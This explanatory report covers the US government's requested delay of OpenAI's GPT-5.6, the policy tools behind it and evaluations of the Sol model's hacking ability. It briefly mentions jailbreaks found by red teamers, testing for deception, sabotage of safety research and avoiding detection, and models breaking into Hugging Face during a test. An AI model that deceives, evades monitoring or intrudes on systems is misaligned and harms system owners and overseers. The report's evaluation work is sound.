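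Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through the accounts a user connects. By contrast, in the summer Work could suggest a task, such as preparing for a meeting in the user's calendar, but Shlok found that nothing happened until he accepted. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots are closely tied to Work, and OpenAI's Work tutorials teach users to personalise a dot by giving it background, setting expectations and correcting it. Because a dot can start a purchase itself, a request for confirmation may be the first the user hears of it. Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, but those tests did not cover Dots, so the score cannot be applied to them.

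## What power did the US government have to ask for a delay?

No law required OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the national cyber director, asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials need no special legal power to make such a request, and a company may refuse. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export law to make Anthropic cut off access to two of its models.

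The GPT-5.6 delay began with a government request. A request creates no obligation, although a company may have strong reasons to accept it. In 2026 the government also dealt with AI developers through voluntary promises, such as an agreement to let the government test a company's models, and through legal duties, which can bring penalties if a company doesn't comply.

### The June executive order

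An executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024) that the Biden administration was using one such act to make AI companies report their safety tests. Roytburg and Nolan noted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that Trump dropped this requirement on his first day back in office. His own order of 2 June 2026 did not impose a similar one.

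Section 3 of the order published by the White House assigns work on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order sets no numerical threshold, and only hacking ability counts, so a model dangerous in biology alone would not qualify.

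The framework was to let a developer do the following:

1. Ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

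Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners. Press accounts, including Roytburg and Nolan's, described it instead as a period before broader release, which comes later. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so a company could follow the framework exactly and still keep the public waiting for more than 30 days. The order calls for access to the model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and does not mention training data or the developer's own safety tests.

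None of this binds a developer. Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does call for binding directives from CISA, but these concern the defence of federal agencies' own networks. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise hacking crimes that involve AI, but this conduct was already illegal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) concluded that the order encourages early access but does not require it.

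The ban on licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials were treating the voluntary process as compulsory could not sue under the order alone. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, warned that developers would have little ability to challenge a designation, since the government keeps the record classified and shares results only "as appropriate".

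Officials and industry figures had already argued over whether a voluntary review would stay voluntary. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review could become licensing. The leaked draft already had the clause against licensing, but it gave the government 90 days with a model, which the final order cut to 30.

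The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. Officials finalised it in early August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it. The June request resembled the order's procedure in involving early access for trusted partners, but it could not have followed that procedure.

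### CAISI and its testing agreements

The government already had a way to test models before their release, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's NIST. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop pointed out.

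OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the office since August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and reported that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones to match the administration's priorities. The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

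These agreements are voluntary. NIST's announcement describes testing, shared research and "voluntary product improvements", and mentions no power to delay or block a release. Within days of the June order, OpenAI also promised to give the government early access to its covered models. Companies sometimes take such promises seriously. In November, WilmerHale advised clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these matched what they were telling Congress and regulators.

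CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described it as only peripherally involved in the decision to delay the release. The article also noted that nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to heed CAISI's findings. CAISI's funding for the year was about $15 million, roughly a sixth of what the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) receives. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so outsiders could not compare what its testers found with what officials decided.

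The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and the request raised concerns about the center's independence.

### The export order to Anthropic

On 12 June, Lutnick signed a letter that legally required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public, or the related Mythos 5. The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was complying but disagreed with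 the decision.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for applying that rule to every foreign person.

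The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Suppose a French engineer in New York asks Fable a question. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country has exported it. But the engineer receives only an answer, and the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. If the engineer is in Paris, the department also has to contend with its own opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already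 have that power.

The government also has a case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology under this definition. The government could also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. According to the Harvard essay, however, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and the rules do not normally treat the mere possibility of copying as a release. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain.

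Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable a week later, as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported. By then Anthropic had lost more than two weeks of sales of its newest public model. Obeying an order can cost a company money even if a court might later strike the order down.

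The letter did not bind OpenAI, but the department could have sent OpenAI a similar one. Sacks said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and used export law only after the company refused. Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. If Sacks is right about the sequence, OpenAI had just seen the government issue an order after a company refused its request. However, Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to use export controls on other models with similar hacking skills.

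### Contracts and possible laws

The government is also a customer that AI companies want to keep. Tillipman (2026) explained in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* how purchasing could make a voluntary review compulsory in practice. An agency might score bidders higher if their models have been through the review. Competitors would then have to take part to keep up, and in time the agency could make participation a condition of bidding. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and was eventually written into law.

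Anthropic's experience had also shown that a dispute with the government could put a company's federal business at risk. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute led the government to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology, although a court temporarily blocked both measures. Three days after the June executive order, a presidential memorandum told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly went against its AI policies. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tillipman described how the government could use contracts to pressure companies, but did not describe an actual threat to OpenAI. Contracts help explain why OpenAI would want to stay on good terms with the government, but they are weaker evidence of pressure than the export order.

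New legislation was a more distant prospect. On 25 June, a House committee unanimously advanced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the office more secure but leave its work largely unchanged. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to have licensed auditors, though not to follow their recommendations. Transformer judged that it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Companies still had a reason to cooperate because, as Tillipman observed, a working voluntary system is the best argument against a mandatory one.

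### Was the delay voluntary?

The administration insisted that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for the public release, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI also presented its cooperation as voluntary.

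Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and that the government's treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. Before OpenAI's announcement, Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) had similarly argued that a promise not to license models means little if officials can severely restrict any model after its release. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". His description fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, since the government used no legal power against OpenAI.

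"Voluntary" was legally accurate but poorly described the choice OpenAI faced. On the day of the preview, Altman wrote in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The request therefore changed the company's plans. According to Axios, Lutnick had spoken to Altman two days earlier and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests that it did not feel free to choose its own release date.

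None of this proves that anyone threatened OpenAI. Axios's source said the company began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. OpenAI also hoped to help shape the framework for future releases. It most likely cooperated because it preferred a short delay to the risk of a longer one.

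An informal request also gives a company less protection than a formal order. Anthropic's customer could challenge the export directive in court because it was a written decision with stated legal grounds. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had no such decision to appeal, and the government had published no criteria for the model to meet.

Some critics therefore wanted Congress to give the government more formal power. Rozenshtein called for a law with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic, despite its own dispute with the government, wanted regulators to have clear authority to block dangerous releases. Its proposal would cover only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to the Miami Herald.

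## How was GPT-5.6 reviewed and cleared?

US officials knew about GPT-5.6 well before they asked OpenAI to restrict it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that by 26 June OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, including at meetings Altman held with the White House in early June. OpenAI was also lobbying over who should test such models. The day after Trump signed the June executive order, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI executive Chris Lehane wanted Trump to give the evaluations to CAISI, whose testing Lehane called "sophisticated". CAISI later tested GPT-5.6, though the lobbying may have had no effect on this.

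### 24 to 26 June: the request and the preview

On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this. He said this was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. The Information broke the story the next day, quoting the memo in which Altman described approval "customer by customer" and hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

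The government did not publicly explain its request. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. The source denied that the administration was taking a more forceful approach to AI companies in general. A White House official told CNN only that the administration was working with AI companies on "shared approaches" to the challenges of the technology.

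CNN's source said that OpenAI and the administration both saw the model as "on par" with Mythos, according to a CNN story republished by Hiru News. Anthropic had two Mythos models: Mythos Preview, from April, and the newer Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department had just forced offline. Quartz (2026) took the comparison to be with Mythos 5. However, OpenAI's published comparison was with Mythos Preview, and Roytburg and Nolan wrote that Sol appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5. The "on par" claim is therefore better supported for Mythos Preview than for Mythos 5.

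The preview opened on Friday 26 June with around 20 companies. They could use the models in Codex or through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software call a model, but not in ChatGPT. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that access was also available through Amazon's Bedrock, a service through which businesses use AI models. These channels suit software developers and large businesses, but OpenAI described the participants only as "trusted partners" and organisations. It did not name them or say how it had chosen them. In April, Anthropic had named its Glasswing launch partners and said publicly how they would use the model.

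Some outsiders had used GPT-5.6 long before the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quoted Pietro Schirano, who runs the design company MagicPath AI, as saying he had tested it "for months". Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that he had lost access to the model and missed it badly, but he didn't say when or why he lost it. The government's request may have shut out some of OpenAI's earlier testers, but his post alone is not enough to establish that.

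OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to learn whether people could still get ordinary work done with the new safeguards, and to reduce needless refusals before the public release. It warned partners that the safeguards might refuse legitimate requests, or pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation.

The company planned to add customers the following week, some of them outside the United States. It is unclear how many it added. On 8 July, The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) still put the number of partners at about 20.

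### Did officials approve the customers, or only learn their names?

OpenAI's announcement and Altman's memo differ on whether officials could keep a customer out. The announcement says only that OpenAI "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

OpenAI executives told reporters on 26 June that the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House made its decisions. Roytburg and Nolan also reported the exchange, and wrote that OpenAI said customers needed government clearance before they got access.

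"Approved" is therefore the better description. OpenAI used that word with its own staff and with reporters. Only the published announcement has the milder wording, which is accurate but leaves out the government's reply. The approval had no legal force, but OpenAI seems to have treated it as a condition of access. None of these accounts mentions a customer that officials turned down, so it is hard to tell whether officials examined the names closely or mostly accepted OpenAI's choices.

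Axios reported that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but had not expected customer-by-customer approval or a limit of around 20 partners at launch.

### Who tested the models?

CAISI ran the government's additional tests during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, according to Axios. More senior officials also took part in the talks. Stan named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office was one of the two that made the request.

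Press accounts name no other US agency as a tester, not even the NSA, which has a role in the executive order. Lutnick had wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6, so the NSA or another security agency may have examined it without saying so, but there is no public evidence either way.

Several organisations outside the US government also tested the models. Some did red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The table shows what each organisation examined and what OpenAI reported in its 9 July system card.

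| Tester | What it examined | What the system card contains |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Unknown | No results in the cybersecurity or safeguards chapters |
| UK AISI | Hacking, sabotage of safety research, ease of monitoring, jailbreaks | Summaries of the findings, with many scores |
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking | Scores on three sets of tests |
| METR | Long software tasks | OpenAI's summary of METR's own report |
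| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Deception and sabotage | A summary with some figures |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | Universal jailbreaks | A description of the work, without names or scores |

Readers can thus learn more about what the British agency found than about what the American one did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had sections on evaluations of the model's hacking ability by CAISI, Irregular and UK AISI. The cybersecurity chapter for GPT-5.6 left out CAISI's section but kept the other two. OpenAI did not explain the omission. In June, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, which may be the reason.

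Much of this testing did not depend on the government's request. The four private organisations had access from 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and worked for over a month. UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs after each. The extra two weeks gave these testers more time before the public release, regardless of how CAISI used that time.

### What did OpenAI change?

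Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration. Smillie (2026) pointed out in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that he did not say what they were.

According to the system card, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards during the same weeks, after UK AISI and the private testers found ways around them, and worked to block the particular jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. Altman may have been referring to these repairs, or to changes that US officials asked for separately, such as stricter screening or different rules for customers. Without a list of changes, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the government's review made the models safer or mainly confirmed work that OpenAI was already doing.

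More is known about Anthropic's bargain with the government. Smillie reported that the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after weeks of discussions that led Anthropic to add cybersecurity safeguards.

### 7 to 9 July: clearance and release

On Tuesday 7 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, citing one source familiar with the situation. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) summarised the story as an approval by the Commerce Department and said it could not immediately verify the report. The updated Axios article credits "the Trump administration" with the decision and says the Commerce Department's role was testing.

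Late that night, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch on Thursday. It also said it was expanding the preview globally in the meantime, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The next day, the White House said that no such permission was required or granted. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* noted that US authorities had not publicly confirmed the reported approval.

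Smillie reported, however, that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from "US government leadership", which is better evidence for a clearance than one anonymous source. The White House's denial makes sense as a legal point, but it is consistent with the most likely sequence of events, in which OpenAI waited until officials told it they had no remaining objection. The Commerce Department probably delivered the message, because CAISI belongs to it and Lutnick had dealt with Altman directly, but this is an inference, and no official put their name to a decision.

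None of the reports mentions conditions on the release, such as a ban on certain customers or countries. The changes Altman mentioned could effectively have been conditions. OpenAI's system card says the company itself judged the safeguards good enough for general release, after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group.

The government did not publish the text of its request, its criteria for approving customers, any test results or any written clearance. OpenAI withheld the list of partners and the details of what it had changed. Both had good reasons to protect some of this, since a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, but a security reason for withholding the criteria is harder to see.

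The length of the review depends on which dates are used. The preview lasted 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July. Counting only to the reported clearance on 7 July gives 12 days, including both dates. OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for a month before the preview, which brings the total to about six weeks. It is unclear how much of that month officials spent running tests themselves, because OpenAI said only that it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities. The public release came exactly two weeks after Altman's memo, so the review took about as long as he had told his staff to expect.

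OpenAI's tone had changed by then. On 26 June the company had objected to long-term government control of access and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". On 9 July Altman said that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next release to go more smoothly. He also called the government's technical abilities "impressive". The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI had wanted CAISI to test models even before the request, and its complaint in June was about keeping the models from most customers. Altman also had an obvious reason to praise officials whose goodwill he would need for his next model.

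### Was GPT-5.6 the first model cleared this way?

Claude Fable 5 was cleared for release before GPT-5.6, if "cleared" means that officials examined a model's safeguards and then allowed its public release. Stan's claim that GPT-5.6 was the first American frontier model to be cleared through a federal review therefore needs qualifying. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. The Commerce Department's export order took it offline three days later, and Anthropic needed the government's permission to bring it back, as Engadget reported. Fable 5 returned before GPT-5.6 came out. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), published on 8 July, described the relaunch as only days old.

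Fable 5 had already been available to the public for three days, but GPT-5.6 appears to be the first American frontier model whose original public release waited for government review.

Mythos Preview is not a counterexample, because Anthropic itself decided to restrict it and did not present the restriction as a step towards selling the same model to everyone a few weeks later. OpenAI intended GPT-5.6 for general sale from the start, and the government influenced who could use it first and when everyone else could.

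The government had already tested other unreleased models through CAISI. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI held back the public release until the government had finished testing.

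## How good is GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking?

GPT-5.6 Sol could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn some of them into working exploits. In one simulation, it took over a small, weakly defended company network in most attempts. OpenAI reported that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself, and rated it High in cybersecurity but not Critical.

In testing, Sol could do more than an ordinary customer could get it to do. The security company Irregular tested it without the cyber safeguards OpenAI adds for the public, and UK AISI did the same in its latest tests.

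### What High and Critical mean

Both definitions depend on the word "hardened". A hardened system is one whose owner has made it difficult to attack, for example by installing updates promptly, switching off unneeded services and limiting what each account can do.

A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automatically carrying out complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in a real operation. It is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many important, hardened, real-world systems without human help, or if, given only a broad goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

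A model that broke into one hardened system through an unknown flaw would therefore count as High. It would not necessarily count as Critical by the first route, which requires many systems and flaws of every severity. In these definitions, OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how a "reasonably hardened" target differs from a hardened one, so it has to decide both when it rates a model.

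### Puzzles and web applications

OpenAI used two tests to check whether the models reached High. The first was a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program, or defeat its encryption, to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI picked 63 public puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computation. Each model got a Linux machine with common security tools. Sol scored 96.7%. Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. All three passed OpenAI's threshold for High.

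Sol's score leaves almost no room for a better model to show improvement. OpenAI had already replaced an earlier set of puzzles for this reason.

The second test, CVE-Bench, uses real flaws in web applications such as online shops and content-management systems. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges because it had technical trouble with the others. The models received a general task but no description of the flaw or source code, so they had to examine each application from outside. OpenAI ran each challenge three times and measured how often a single attempt succeeded. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so the test mainly measured consistency, which matters because an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to notice.

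OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier ones, but it published the scores only in a chart. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the chart as showing scores above 90%.

The August versions of Sol and Luna, which OpenAI tuned for everyday chat, were also rated High, although Luna fell below the threshold on CVE-Bench. OpenAI also tested these versions on its own simulated networks, counting a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Sol passed 10 of the 12 scenarios for which it has a result, and Luna passed 8 of 13. GPT-5.5 had passed 12 of 13. Sol's lower pass rate may not mean much. It failed a scenario about getting past a firewall that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, GPT-5.4 had failed and GPT-5.5 had passed. That pattern looks more like chance than changes in skill.

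### The search for a Critical result

VulnLMP was the most important test for ruling out Critical. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and asked it to find new flaws and turn them into exploits. Sol had tools that let it pursue many lines of investigation at once over several days. A crash counted only as a lead, since most crashes are useless to an attacker. For further credit, Sol needed a reproducible result and proof of its effect from a checking system it did not control.

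Sol found credible flaws in how hardened programs handle memory. In some cases it gained limited control, such as the ability to read or change data that should have been off limits. With one flaw, GPT-5.5 had only managed to crash the program, while Sol got as far as controlled exploitation. But Sol never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, it searched widely enough but judged poorly which leads were worth pursuing.

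This is good evidence against a Critical rating, though outsiders can't tell how strong it is. OpenAI's account doesn't name the software or give the number of projects or runs. It describes the campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time" but doesn't specify who or what redirected them. If people did, Sol failed even with some human help, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about what Sol could do alone.

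OpenAI applied Sol's result to Terra and Luna as well, because they are smaller and did worse on tests such as the puzzles.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

OpenAI used three further tests, which had no High or Critical threshold, to compare models. At least some of them involve V8 and SpiderMonkey, the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run code from web pages.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success |
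|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, each with source code, a short description and the fix | Progress through up to 16 milestones, the last being full control of the program |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in C and C++ programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, each with a description and an input that triggers it | Using the flaw to retrieve a secret from a remote machine |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, with source code, the relevant files and the general type of flaw | An input that triggers the flaw in the vulnerable version, with checks against fixed versions |

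SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find a flaw when it knows roughly where to look. The other two start with a known flaw and test whether the model can exploit it. ExploitGym is the stricter of the two because it gives no credit for partial progress. An AI judge also has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with time limits of two and six hours.

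Sol did best of OpenAI's models on ExploitGym for a given amount of output, with Terra close to GPT-5.5 and Luna close to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later version for vetted security professionals, did better still. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face in July during a test on ExploitGym.

Mowshowitz read Sol's ExploitBench score as above 70%. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and its score for that flaw is the share of 16 milestones it reaches in at least one attempt. A model that reaches 12 milestones scores 75% even if it never gains full control, so Sol's score is not the percentage of cases in which it took full control.

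A joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by UK AISI and CAISI shows how large the difference can be. It also gave average results for the leading US models, which it did not name. These models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but gained full control on an average of only 20 of the 41 flaws (CAISI, 2026). Even full control of V8 is not enough to take over a user's computer, because a complete browser has further defences that the test leaves out.

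### Irregular's tests on real products

Tests built on known flaws can be repeated exactly, but they can't show whether a model would find new ones. Searching for flaws in live products can show this, but the results depend on the target, the timing and luck. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* aims to make such a search repeatable. The model faces current, off-the-shelf software and devices with their normal defences, and every run starts from the same set-up with the same goal. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look.

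Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, compared with 11 of 205, or 5%, for GPT-5.5. The totals differ because some devices were unavailable.

| Difficulty | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 | 3 of 44 |
| Medium | 10 of 77 | 5 of 80 |
| Hard | 4 of 67 | 3 of 69 |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 12 |

The success rate was 10%, and each success meant breaking the security of a product that people were using. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a zero-day in a popular database server that let someone with a read-only account take over the whole database. Irregular estimated that an experienced person would need several days to find and exploit the flaw. Another zero-day affected several current phone models with the latest updates, and let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. Irregular reported all the flaws to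 those responsible for fixing them.

GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, and each success with Sol cost about the same as with GPT-5.5 or slightly more. Irregular therefore called Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5.

Its two other sets of tests gave similar results. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out an attack in several stages, Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once. It succeeded in 28% of attempts, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Both models solved all 22 of Irregular's shorter challenges at least once. Sol had a 98% success rate at attacks on simulated networks, but only 56% on tasks that required it to avoid detection, which a criminal would need to do to stay inside a company's systems for weeks.

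Irregular later tested Sol again, on a newer version of FrontierCyber, to compare it with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15%) and Astra solved 86. Neither solved an Elite challenge. The rise from 10% to 15% doesn't show that Sol had improved, because the set of challenges had changed, so the comparison with Astra on the same set is more informative. Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges and 14% of the Easy ones, so the difficulty labels, which are partly predictions, were a poor guide to what Sol would find difficult.

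### The simulated company networks

UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit one after another. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

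Ten attempts per model are too few to measure such a difference well. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.07), just above the conventional 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 35% to 93% for Sol and about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5.

One different result would noticeably change this comparison. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts. If that is the right comparison, the p-value rises to about 0.18, which is not statistically significant. FrontierCyber has far more challenges, but successes were so rare that the difference between the models is not statistically significant there either.

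Sol was probably better at hacking than GPT-5.5, because most of the separate tests favor it, but they don't establish how much better. On UK AISI's expert-level puzzles, Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, although the margins of error overlap. Neither model finished a second range, Doing Life, but Sol reached step 21 of 23 on three of its attempts and GPT-5.5 on one. This range has antivirus software on every machine and some older, less secure features switched off, though UK AISI considers it about as difficult overall as The Last Ones.

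UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone directed it to and it already had access. The ranges don't test gaining access, which is often a large part of a real attack. CAISI listed other ways The Last Ones differs from a real network: it has no defenders, actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty, and its designers put in a route for the attacker to find. Real company networks are also larger and more complicated.

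The ranges may also understate what a model can do. UK AISI stops each attempt after 100 million tokens, though an attacker with enough money could keep going. UK AISI said in May that recent models would probably get further with more tokens.

In December, UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which has stronger defences. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range's designers reviewed the network's security and planted no route for an attacker. Sol failed every attempt to solve it. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)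 cautioned that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error had given the model a head start.

### Was "High, not Critical" the right rating?

Sol was at least High. Irregular saw it find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used products, which closely fits the second half of that definition.

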